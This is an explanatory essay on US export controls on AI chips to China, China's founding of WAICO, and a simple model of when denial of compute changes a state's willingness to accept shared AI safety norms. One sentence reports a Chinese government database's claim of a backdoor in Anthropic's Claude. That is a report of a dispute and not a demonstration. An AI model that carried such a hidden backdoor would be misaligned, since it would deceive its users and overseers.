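# Exclusion from compute and China's participation in shared AI safety norms

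## What has China been denied, and which safety norms are at issue?

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted China's access to the most advanced AI chips. Over roughly the same period, governments have begun to work out shared expectations about how developers should build, test and use AI so that it does not cause serious harm. Some in China argue that a country cut off from the hardware has less at stake in safety norms led by Western states, and more reason to found its own bodies. In July 2026, founding states signed the agreement to create one such body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental organisation with headquarters in Shanghai.

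The argument depends on the words "exclusion" and "norms". Each covers several things, and the argument is more plausible for some than for others.

### Compute and the chips behind it

Compute is the processing power that developers need to train and run AI systems. A large AI model consists of billions of adjustable numbers. In training, computers process huge amounts of text or other data and repeatedly adjust those numbers to improve the model's predictions. Running the finished model requires new calculations for every word it produces. Both training and running a model consist mainly of multiplying large tables of numbers. Specialised chips, the best known of which come from the American company Nvidia, do thousands of these multiplications at once.

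An advanced chip needs fast memory and fast connections to other chips as well as raw speed. A processor sits idle while it waits for data from memory, and a big training run spreads over thousands of chips that must constantly exchange results. A developer with older chips can partly compensate by using more of them, but this takes more electricity and more time is lost moving data around. A shortage of good chips therefore limits both what a country's laboratories can train and how many people and firms can use the resulting models. The country can still use published research and openly released models from abroad, and China makes its own AI chips, such as Huawei's Ascend line.

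A company can also use a chip without owning it. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), describes "remote access" as using the computing power of chips in another company's data centre, typically by renting capacity. For several years, Chinese firms relied on remote access to use chips they could not buy.

### Four years of chip controls

An export control requires a government licence before listed goods, software or services may go to certain countries or buyers. How restrictive it is depends on the licensing policy. Officials may review applications case by case, which leaves approval open, or apply a "presumption of denial", which means they refuse by default. Some of the most important changes since 2022 have been switches between these two policies.

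The present controls date from 7 October 2022, when the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which handles export licences, announced them in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). From the start, they aimed to restrict China's ability both to buy and to manufacture certain high-end chips with military applications.

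BIS tightened the rules on 17 October 2023. According to the legal news service Mondaq (2023), the changes extended the controls to more types of chipmaking equipment, to chips less capable than those covered in 2022, and to more countries. Chips bound for a third country now also needed a licence if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau.

That phrase left a gap, as *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (*National Law Review*, 2026) explains. The rule did not expressly cover whether chips were "for" a Chinese company if a Malaysian data centre bought them and rented time on them to that company. The market behaved as if they were not, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the top importers of advanced AI chips. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, speaking on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, called ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, a top customer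 of Oracle's and Google's cloud services. He put Malaysia's additions at around three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, about as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, with a lot of it for ByteDance and other Chinese companies. These are one analyst's figures, but they suggest that China still had access to American compute in those years.

The Biden administration's last attempt to control the flow of AI chips was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025), by the law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed, describes the rule's three tiers of countries. A US-led group had almost free access. Dozens of middle-tier countries, including India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, faced national caps. China, Russia, Iran and other states under US arms embargoes had no access. Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025, but on 13 May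 BIS announced in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that it was withdrawing the rule, so the caps never applied. BIS did not relax controls on China at that point, and Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* records two warnings it issued. Anyone who used Huawei's Ascend chips risked violating US export rules, and supplying chips to data centres that train models for Chinese firms was a "red flag" for possible weapons or military-intelligence use.

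Then came a partial opening. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that approved customers in China could buy Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip though not the company's best. The rule that followed, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), took effect on 15 January 2026 and moved the H200 and comparable chips from presumed denial to case-by-case review. The conditions are elaborate:

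- Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of the total that the maker has shipped to customers in the United States.
- The exporter must certify that no American order will wait because of the sale.
- An independent laboratory with headquarters in the United States must check the chips before they leave the country.
- The Chinese recipient must screen its own customers, and the exporter must list remote users from China and other embargoed countries.

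All of this protects American supply or guards against misuse by unauthorised parties, and none of it concerns whether the buyer tests its AI models for dangerous capabilities. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, gave a commercial reason for the change in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), saying that controlled sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". Oddly, the rule meant that a Chinese company might get a licence to install H200s in China, while its site in Malaysia still faced presumed denial.

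The November 2026 rule covers rented computing power. BIS released the text, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on 16 November, and it took effect on 19 November. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre, wherever it is, will use the chips to provide a significant volume of computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a "Country Group D:5" country. That group is the American list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. The document uses the term "Super Intelligence" where earlier ones used "AI", because an executive order changed the official term.

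The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a score that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles, according to the *National Law Review*'s *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Linked data centres are counted together, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by splitting a customer between buildings. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's conversion of the threshold to about 750 H100 or H200 chips. That is a small cluster for a laboratory that wants to train a leading model.

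The duty continues after the sale, so a foreign data centre that takes on a large Chinese customer next year will need a licence even for chips it installed long ago. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS will review applications case by case, and it exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people.

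A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the Bureau of Industry and Security sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if they report their purchases. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, also lists the United Arab Emirates among the destinations that need licences, with an exception for preapproved entities. The rule also formally ended the Diffusion Rule. China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures (EconoTimes, *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule*, 2026).

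It is unclear how strong the rental rule's legal basis is. WilmerHale points out that BIS had earlier advised that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside its regulations, and had supported a bill in Congress that would have extended its powers. According to the National Law Review, BIS now maintains that the 2023 wording prohibited such rentals all along. In practice, Chinese firms did rent computing capacity, which matters more than BIS's current reading for the history of what China could use.

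| In force from | Chips shipped to China | Chips for a Chinese firm's own site abroad | Chips rented from others abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licence needed for high-end chips | No rule based on the buyer's headquarters | Open |
| Late 2023 | Licence needed for a wider range of chips | Licence needed | Legally unsettled, widely practised |
| January 2026 | H200 class: case by case; better chips: presumed denial | Presumed denial | Legally unsettled, widely practised |
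| November 2026 | As before | Licence needed | Licence needed above 12 million TPP, case by case |

Compute denial, meaning the use of export controls to keep a country from buying or renting advanced chips, has therefore been partial for most of the period. It eased in one respect ten months before it tightened in another. If compute denial drives China's behaviour in safety forums, that behaviour should be related to the timing of these changes.

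### Denied, left out, or unwilling

People who say that China is "excluded" from AI may mean that it cannot get the technology, that others wrote the rules without inviting it, or that it considered the rules and declined them. Chip controls exclude China in the first sense. They deny it goods, but a state can be subject to such controls and still take part in every negotiation.

China is not part of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on technology supply chains. It began in December 2025, when the United States, Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel signed its founding declaration. In November 2026, days before Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping were to meet in Shenzhen, the United States and nine partners signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The partners were the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Australia,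 India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (VOA, 2026). The signatories pledged to act together against economic coercion and supply disruptions, to stop the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, and to protect the ports, power, communications and computer networks the supply chain relies on.

When Pax Silica launched in 2025, the State Department said it was not meant to isolate any one country. Asked about the new declaration, however, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed closed, exclusive groupings and dividing countries along ideological lines. Her complaint about exclusivity has some force, because a group formed to reduce dependence on "coercive" suppliers and stop smuggling was probably not meant to include China. But Pax Silica is a supply-chain group, and the commitments VOA describes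 do not cover how developers should test models or what they should refrain from building. China's absence from the group is therefore poor evidence that it has no voice on AI safety.

Membership in Pax Silica also does not guarantee access to chips, because a member can still need a licence. Singapore signed both Pax Silica declarations, and in the same month BIS put it on the list of five countries with a high risk of diversion.

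Refusal is a third situation, in which China has the chance to endorse a norm and declines. In September 2024 it sent a delegation to a summit in Seoul on the military use of AI, but did not join the roughly 60 states, including the United States, that endorsed a "blueprint for action" there. Resentment over chips may have contributed to such a decision, and the strong form of the Chinese argument claims something close to that, but the claim needs evidence about motives. Calling all three situations "exclusion" assumes this link without showing it.

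The remedies also differ. A licence can restore access to compute, and an invitation can bring an absent state into talks, but neither does much for a state that objects to the content of the rules.

### Three kinds of safety norm

A safety norm is a shared expectation, legally binding or not, about how AI should be built, tested or used to avoid serious harm. Sorting norms by what a state gets in return for complying helps in judging who will accept them.

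Risk-reduction measures, such as hotlines, keep accidents and misunderstandings from growing into crises. In September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese Vice Premier, He Lifeng, discussed an emergency mechanism through which each government would notify the other of serious AI incidents. As of mid-November, according to Reuters reporting relayed by VOA, the mechanism was not yet working and the two governments still communicated mostly through direct contact between senior officials. A government wants information from its rival in an emergency regardless of what chips it owns. BIS stated in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury, which Bessent heads, had directed and written the rental rule with the National Security Council.

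Mutual restraint means limits on what both sides build or deploy. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A joint cap on the compute used in a single training run would be far more demanding. Each side restrains itself in exchange for the other's restraint, so each has to believe that the other is complying, and each will consider how the limit would affect its position relative to its rival.

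Club standards are rules that reward compliance with membership or market access. The abandoned Diffusion Rule included a clear example. A data-centre company from a middle-tier country could apply for certification as a "validated end user" if it overhauled its compliance programme and reassessed its business with arms-embargoed countries. Hughes Hubbard & Reed calculated that a certified company could obtain more than six times the computing power otherwise allowed for its whole country. Chinese companies had no way to obtain chips by meeting these conditions. Denying compute removes the reason to comply with this type of standard almost by definition.

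The same practice can be a risk-reduction measure or a club standard, depending on how it is used. Bessent said before the Shenzhen meeting that Washington and Beijing would look for ways to share methods of testing advanced AI systems. A common test between two rivals who each fear an accident is a risk-reduction measure. If a government made that test a condition for buying chips, it would become a club standard, and a state that could not buy the chips even if it complied would have little reason to do so.

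## What does the Chinese argument say, and who makes it?

Chinese officials and scholars rarely set out the whole argument from chips to safety norms in one place. They supply different parts of it, which fit together roughly like this:

1. The United States denies China advanced chips in the name of security, which shows that American talk of AI safety serves to contain China.
2. A state that its rival treats this way gains little from safety norms it did not help to write.
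3. It therefore puts its effort into bodies whose rules it can shape.
4. As that effort moves elsewhere, the safety norms that China and Western states share grow weaker.

The first premise concerns trust and the second concerns interests, so moving from one to the other requires an extra assumption. A government may be sure that its rival acts in bad faith and still want early warning of that rival's accidents. The second premise also assumes that a country without the chips has no seat where states draft norms, which does not follow. The third step does not rule out a state founding its own body and still attending the others. The fourth holds only if the new body draws effort away from the old ones or promotes different rules. If its members adopted the tests for dangerous capabilities that Western governments use, the norm would reach more countries.

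People who make this argument may draw either of two conclusions. In the strong form, China will not accept shared rules as long as it cannot get the chips. In the weak form, the controls damage trust and slow cooperation. The strong form depends on all four premises, while the weak form depends on little more than the first, which need not even be true if enough people in Beijing believe it. If the strong form is right, China would reject even a mechanism for reporting AI accidents. If only the weak form is right, China would agree to one, but late and with little content, and talks would stall after each new round of restrictions.

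### Official complaints about monopoly and exclusion

The earliest of the three main official texts is the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), a list of principles from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Xi Jinping announced it on 18 October 2023 at a forum for partners in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas investment programme, according to the *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). China then sent the text to the UN Secretary-General in a *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023).

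The announcement came one day after Washington tightened its chip controls. Officials can hardly have drafted the principles overnight, so if they had chip rules in mind, these were probably the original ones from October 2022. The text mentions neither chips nor the United States, but it opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI" and disrupting the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures".

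China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs complained about being cut off from supply, and in the same text it asked for more shared rules. Apart from the complaint, much of the text would look ordinary in a Western safety document. The ministry called for a risk-based testing system, for AI that stays under human control, and for systems that people can review, monitor and trace. It asked major countries in particular to be prudent about military AI. It also backed UN discussions about an international institution to govern AI, with "equal rights, equal opportunities, and equal rules for all countries".

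Premier Li Qiang came closer to naming the chip problem on 26 July 2025, when he opened the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai. He said that "technological monopoly, controls and restrictions" would turn AI into "an exclusive game for a small number of countries and enterprises". According to a Bloomberg report that TechCentral carried, he acknowledged that a semiconductor shortage was a major bottleneck, though he did not name any country. Sobhan (2025) reports in *China calls for global 'consensus' on AI regulation* that Li also warned about limits on talent exchange.

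In the same speech, Li proposed the organisation that became WAICO. According to TechNode's *China proposes new global AI cooperation organization, headquarter planned in Shanghai* (2025), he said its purpose was to strengthen AI governance, respond to the needs of the Global South (broadly, developing countries) and narrow the digital divide. *Global Solidarity in the AI Era* (2025), from WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, lists his three proposals as wider access, more cooperation on innovation and stronger joint governance.

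How confrontational the speech seems depends on who reports it. *Chinese premier calls for early formation of global AI governance framework* (2025), the English summary from the state news agency Xinhua, leads with his call for global rules that have broad consensus and doesn't mention chips or monopoly. They may have been left out only to keep the summary short. Still, a foreign diplomat who relied on Xinhua would have seen only an invitation, while Bloomberg's readers would have seen mainly a protest, with the invitation as a secondary point.

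Xi himself gave the keynote a year later, on 17 July 2026, when WAICO already existed. Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and any country putting its own security ahead of everyone else's, but never mentioned chips or export controls. Associated Press reporters Ng and Chan (2026), in *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*, took his remarks as a rebuke to the United States for its curbs on sharing technology. They are very likely right, but the link to those curbs is their inference.

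The placement of that sentence matters more than its wording, because Xi put it in the part of the speech about safety, right after a call for early warning systems, emergency response and permanent human control over AI. No other passage in the three texts brings the complaint about American security policy so close to safety. But he did not make one depend on the other. Later in the speech he asked for a "consensus-based global governance framework at an early date" and for constant work to "forestall loss of control".

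In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of expert comments, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, called this Xi's first known reference to loss-of-control risks specific to AI. She doubted that he meant the same thing as Western safety researchers, because Chinese officials also use "control" to mean political control and a preference for domestic technology. Even so, nearly four years of chip controls had not made the Chinese leadership quieter about AI risk. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group wrote that decision makers in Beijing saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem when Chinese models lagged, but pay more attention now that those models are approaching the frontier.

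The official reason for WAICO does not match the third premise either, which is that China builds institutions because others have excluded it. Xi said China founded WAICO "to answer the call of the Global South", and he warned against "new historical injustice" in AI. In his account, developing countries are the ones excluded, and China provides for them. He promised them 5,000 places on training courses and seminars over five years, and promised 30 countries the use of a Chinese AI system for weather warnings. In the DigiChina collection, Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China called WAICO a bid to compete with the United States over AI governance and a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies. She thought it might appeal to countries that cannot afford the leading American models and do not want to take rules from institutions they had no part in building. Her view is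 close to the second and third premises, but she is an outside analyst and applies them mostly to countries other than China.

### Xiao Qian on distrust and limited cooperation

Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing, gives the fullest Chinese statement of the premises, though she rejects the strong conclusion. In *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, published in March, Xiao (2026) writes that the American-led AI framework is widely seen in China as "an exclusive system of rules and technological alliances", and that the talk of security is believed to hide an intent to contain China's development. This is the first premise almost word for word, but she presents it as a common perception and does not say whether she shares it. She states the fourth premise as her own view, writing that some countries are consolidating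 rules through their alliances and leaving out many others, including China, and that this makes the governance of global risks less effective.

Xiao's essay explains how distrust could block an agreement that would benefit both sides. According to Xiao, people in Western security policy tend to think that rules and transparency can build trust over time, while Chinese diplomats more often think trust has to exist before cooperation begins. If she is right, a chip ban could damage safety talks more than American officials expect, because they would see the talks as a way to repair the relationship, while their Chinese counterparts would think the relationship was too poor for talks.

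But Xiao thinks AI weakens this logic, because an AI system that gets out of control can do harm across borders whatever the two governments think of each other. She therefore recommends forms of cooperation that do not require prior trust and mostly aim to reduce risk: exchanging information about accidents, agreeing on basic principles for high-risk uses, and keeping communication channels open in a crisis.

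Shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, Xiao (2026) wrote in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* that treating China only as a rival "risks narrowing the space for practical cooperation on shared risks". She listed export controls among the policies that Washington increasingly frames as national security. But she also reported that Chinese and American experts had kept up serious unofficial talks, known as Track II dialogues, on subjects such as loss of control and the misuse of AI in biology. Those talks continued while the controls were in force, which counts against the strong form of the argument, that the controls rule out cooperation on safety, at least among experts who do not speak for their governments.

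In another essay, *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao asks both countries to "decouple the governance of risks from the competition over capabilities". Her precedent is the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union set up hotlines and signed arms control agreements during their rivalry. Her position is nearly the reverse of the strong form of the argument, "no chips, so no shared rules", which ties risk governance to the competition over capabilities.

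Xiao (2026) gives the clearest version of the weak form in her September essay, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. She argues that the main obstacles to official talks are political and that both governments would make progress easier by "avoiding additional rounds of sanctions or technology restrictions immediately preceding a dialogue". She asks for restraint in timing and does not make repealing existing controls a condition. Washington did not take the advice and published the rule on rented computing power in November, around the time of the Trump–Xi meeting in Shenzhen.

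In the same essay, Xiao describes several disputes from the summer of 2026 that make it hard to attribute the distrust to chips. After the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model, people in Washington argued over whether Chinese firms had copied American models through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Treasury Secretary Bessent floated sanctions, and China's Commerce Ministry accused the Americans of "AI hegemonism". The United States restricted imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots. A Chinese government database reported what it called a backdoor in Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, and the Chinese firm Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude. Any of these disputes could have damaged a dialogue even without the chip rules, so a slow negotiation is only limited evidence for the weak form.

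She also faults Beijing, writing that it has not publicly set out a clear agenda for the new dialogue and so has let the United States propose many of the topics. This problem is separate from exclusion, since China does not need Nvidia chips to propose its own topics.

### Who holds the strong form?

Neither the three official texts nor Xiao's essays contain the claim that China will refuse shared safety rules until it gets chips. Xiao writes in English for foreign readers, and someone in the larger Chinese-language debate may well hold this view, but the people who speak for China abroad have mostly said the opposite.

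MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects many of their statements. At the World Economic Forum in January 2025, the month of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned of "reckless competition" between countries and offered to help work out "robust rules" for AI under the United Nations. Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council in July 2023 that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Xue Lan, Zeng Yi and Andrew Yao, senior scientists and policy scholars who help lead China's AI safety institute, have all expressed concern that superhuman AI could be deadly. Xue also said in April 2026 that existing international agreements on AI were "fragmented and not as effective as they should be". He was describing something like the result in the fourth premise, but he did not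 blame chip controls for it in the quoted remark.

MIRI, an American group that wants governments to coordinate on AI, selected these statements because they are encouraging, so the collection cannot show how common the opposite view is. Ding offered cooperation under the United Nations, where China has a permanent seat on the Security Council and considerable influence over the agenda. His offer is evidence that China wants rules, but it is little evidence of whether China would accept rules written by Western states, which is the harder case and the one the second premise describes.

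Chinese specialists outside government have also continued to argue for cooperation. In Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Kwan Yee Ng and Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, discussed how to build on recent summits to establish global norms. In a later interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, Tse discussed export controls, Huawei's rise, shared red lines and common frameworks for managing risk.

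Outsiders draw the harsher conclusions. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* asserts that the contest between the United States and China over chips and models has delayed an international framework for safe AI. The most vivid version of the argument is in Silicon Ranch's *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, a newsletter essay by an American who disagrees with it. The essay sums up the argument by asking "why would you listen to the person who just stabbed you in the chest" about your health. Even this version concludes only that China will be less willing to adopt Western safety practices, not that it will refuse to.

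### Are export controls a form of AI safety?

The stabbing image is part of a dispute about vocabulary. In "Why We Shouldn't Call Export Controls 'AI Safety'", Zilan Qian, a programme associate at the Oxford China Policy Lab, objected to Americans who treat the two as one subject. According to Silicon Ranch, her central claim is that this confusion hinders AI safety work in China and elsewhere because it leads Americans to offend the people they hope to work with. Her examples include American researchers who told Chinese acquaintances about their work on export controls and assumed that they would approve. She cites the saying "your butt decides your head", meaning that people's views depend on their position. Qian has also argued, in *Bridge or Border*, that making scientists choose between the United States and China leaves the world less able to withstand shared threats.

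Her case bears on the first premise in a way that neither Xi's nor Xiao's does. If Americans themselves describe chip controls as safety policy, they are already calling containment "safety", and a Chinese listener does not need to suspect that safety is a cover for it. The remedy is also much easier than lifting the controls. Washington could keep them all and defend them as national security policy, and researchers could stop presenting them as a common good.

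Silicon Ranch concedes part of this. Some American researchers reason that everyone wants to avoid catastrophe, that the spread of powerful AI makes catastrophe more likely, and that everyone should therefore support controls that limit the spread. The essay objects that this reasoning skips the question of who gets to keep the technology. People can agree that it is safer for few to have it than many and still disagree bitterly about who those few should be. But the essay maintains that the controls do reduce the risk, and that accurate labels should not depend on whether the other side likes them.

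It also gives reasons to think controls and cooperation can coexist. Different organisations usually handle each, so a Chinese laboratory can work with a safety group that had nothing to do with the chip rules. Some cooperation on safety frameworks has succeeded while the controls were in force. Chinese companies and officials also have their own reasons to fear dangerous AI, so it is condescending to assume they will take precautions only with Western help.

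The last of these is the strongest point, but a Chinese company that tests its models out of self-interest makes them safer without joining any shared norm, and it may keep the results to itself. The claim about past success lacks a comparison, since nobody knows how much more the two sides would have achieved without the controls. The first reply works better for private groups than for governments, because Chinese officials who discuss AI safety with Washington are dealing with the government that restricts their country's access to chips.

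The essay even concedes that controls which hold back China's leading models hamper engagement unnecessarily, because current models seem to the author well below the level of serious danger. It suggests that the United States could stop all chip sales to China and let Chinese companies rent computing power under monitoring. In 2026 the United States did roughly the opposite, allowing some chip sales and then restricting rental.

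### Official statements as bargaining positions

A government that wants chips has a reason to exaggerate how much controls harm everyone else. China's leaders also had other audiences in mind. Xi launched the 2023 initiative at a forum for Belt and Road partners, and both speeches in Shanghai offered help to developing countries. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, pointed out that such lines are not meant to persuade policymakers in Washington. China's leaders may therefore use a phrase like "exclusive game" as much to recruit partners as to describe a grievance.

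Chinese leaders' statements of concern about safety call for the same skepticism. Lu argued in that collection that these leaders have a growing incentive to show that they share foreign audiences' worries, particularly in countries where Chinese companies hope to sell AI. She left open whether they would act on those worries, and noted that China still places only modest requirements on developers of the underlying models.

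Some remarks deserve more weight because they go against the speaker's interests. Li publicly admitted that China was short of chips, which does not help its image as an AI power, although the admission also helped justify spending on domestic production. Xiao's criticism of Beijing for lacking a public agenda is more telling because it weakens the case that Washington alone is holding up the talks.

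The strong form would make a natural bargaining position. A negotiator who thought the United States badly wanted safety cooperation could offer it in return for chips and threaten to withhold it otherwise. Chinese officials may have said such things in private. In the three public texts, they ask for both open access to technology and common rules, without making the rules conditional on access.

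## When would losing access to compute make a state less willing to accept safety norms?

The strong form of the Chinese argument assumes that a state without chips gets too little out of shared safety rules to accept them. Whether that is true depends on the rule. A simple participation condition helps to show why. A state joins if

S + R + A − C > O

S is the reduction in the state's own risk from accidents and misuse. R is what the state gains, beyond S, when other states hold back. A is the access or status that comes with membership, such as the right to buy chips or help draft the rules. C is what the state loses by complying, including any systems it gives up and any secrets inspectors learn. O is the outside option, the best result the state can get without joining, and is assumed to be zero for now.

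The numbers in this table are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

| Norm | S | R | A | C | S + R + A − C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Club standard, no access in return | 3 | 2 | 0 | 6 | −1 |
| Club standard, with access to chips | 3 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Training limit, for a state that is behind | 2 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Training limit, for a state that is level | 2 | 3 | 0 | 7 | −2 |

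### Hotlines and club standards

A hotline gives a state early warning of its rival's accidents, and the only downside is some embarrassment when the state has to report its own. The net benefit is 3 whether or not the state has access to chips.

Under the club standard, by contrast, the state loses 1 by joining without access. An A of 1 only brings it to zero, so in whole numbers A must be at least 2 for the state to gain by joining. Trade negotiations show how strong this kind of incentive can be. *Contested multilateralism* (Morse and Keohane, 2014) describes how developed countries moved talks on patents and other intellectual property into the negotiations that created the World Trade Organization. Developing countries had wanted looser patent rules, but they accepted a stricter agreement in 1994 because they would have lost the accompanying tariff cuts if they had refused.

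Some proposals for AI would use chips in the same way. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members would have little reason to export the best AI chips to a "compute haven" that lacked safeguards. The paper also notes that these chips are hard to stockpile. A member could not easily collect a decade's supply and then leave, so the incentive to stay would last as long as the supply did. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, lists other possible rewards, namely trade and a joint research initiative that would pool money and talent.

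Whether denial makes a club standard less attractive depends on the comparison. Before October 2022, Chinese companies could buy the best American chips without promising anything about safety, so a standard that offered them those chips would have added nothing. Denial gives the United States something to offer, and A rises if compliance would restore the supply. A stays at zero if nothing China does on safety will restore it. China has mostly been in this second position, since even the H200 licences do not depend on safety testing.

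Scarcity can also raise C. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economic model of a pause between two rival AI powers, Gan (2026) notes that customer services, capability research and safety research all draw on the same chips. A laboratory that is short of chips therefore gives up more when it spends computing time on safety tests. Denying a state chips could thus make it less willing to accept a testing norm, even one unrelated to chip access. The effect is probably small for a test that takes a few days and larger for a rule that reserves a fixed share of compute for safety research.

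### Why a state that is behind may favour limits

Suppose a norm caps the compute that a developer may use in a single training run. A state that is behind gains from the leader's restraint, because the leader would otherwise pull further away. It may give up less than it gains, since it lacks the chips for many runs above the cap. A state that is level with its rival gains less from the rival's restraint and gives up the chance to take the lead, so it may lose more than it gains. Chip controls that push a state from level to behind could therefore turn it from an opponent of the cap into a supporter.

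This claim is theoretical, and the support for it is indirect. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a cap of this kind signed by China and NATO members. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones and writes that signatories' incentives "may depend sensitively" on the gap. A simple calculation suggests how the gap changes the incentives of the state that is behind.

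*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) examines two rivals who could each break an agreement and race. If each values winning about 1.5 times as much as the existing balance of power, and breaking the agreement first gives at most a 75% chance of winning, then a perceived catastrophe risk of about 10% could be enough to keep both in the agreement. A rough calculation sets the value of the existing balance at 1, victory at 1.5, and both defeat and catastrophe at 0. Racing is then worth 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125 if there is no risk of catastrophe, and an 11% risk lowers that to 1, the same as the existing balance.

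If a state has a 40% chance of winning the race because it is short of chips, racing is worth only 0.6 to it, so it prefers the agreement even if it sees no risk of catastrophe.

But the result depends on how much the state likes the existing balance. If it values that balance at 0.5, racing becomes the better choice again, and only a catastrophe risk above about 17% would keep it in the agreement. A government that resents American dominance in chips may well see a training cap as a way to make that dominance permanent. A state that is behind but gaining has a similar reason to object, because a cap that does it little harm today could stop it from overtaking in three years. So chip controls that hold China back permanently would make a cap more attractive to Beijing, while controls that spur a successful domestic chip industry could make it less attractive.

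The leader also has to sign any agreement, and it normally has more to give up. Gan's model gives one reason a gap in compute might still help the two sides reach one. In the model, both countries stop advancing their AI but continue safety research, and each can secretly restart. A follower that is six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, because 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from methods that spread from the leader, and this source runs out as the gap closes. With the leader's compute, the follower would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it from a secret restart would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

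On this account, the leader can pause partly because its rival is short of chips. That advantage does not last, because both countries' stocks of compute keep growing during the pause and a secret restart would need less and less time to succeed. In Gan's main example, the agreement stops being sustainable after about 19 months, and if monitoring costs twice as much, it is never sustainable. These numbers illustrate a scenario and are not estimates of what the United States or China can do. Gan also counts only the money and effort that monitoring takes, not the danger that inspectors learn things that weaken the inspected state. Coe and Vaynman, whose work Gan cites, consider that danger a reason why arms control is rare.

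### What a parallel institution changes

So far the outside option has been worth zero. Suppose that a parallel institution opens, that membership is worth 2 to the state, and that the state must choose between the two bodies. The hotline, and the training limit for a state that is behind, are each worth 3, so the state would still choose either of them over the new institution. The club standard with an A of 2 is worth only 1, so the state would choose the new institution instead. The club's members would have to raise A to at least 4 for the state to prefer their standard.

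If the state can belong to both institutions, it receives the 2 from the new one whatever it decides about the old one. The 2 then cancels out of the comparison, so an A of 2 is enough again. A parallel institution therefore affects the choice mainly when the state can join only one.

States that build an alternative institution often keep working within the existing one. In 2009 Germany and its partners founded the International Renewable Energy Agency because they thought the older International Energy Agency neglected renewables. The United States resisted the plan. By January 2013, according to Morse and Keohane, the United States and all but two of the older agency's other members had signed up to the new one, and the older agency seemed to have become more positive about renewables. China has also long combined the two approaches. *China's approach to global economic governance* (Wang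 and Sampson, 2021) found that in trade and development finance it worked within multilateral bodies while building bilateral and regional alternatives.

Double membership does have drawbacks. Two bodies might require incompatible tests, so companies would pay for both, which raises C. If a government already gets the status it wants from a body in Shanghai, a seat in a Western-led forum adds less, which lowers A.

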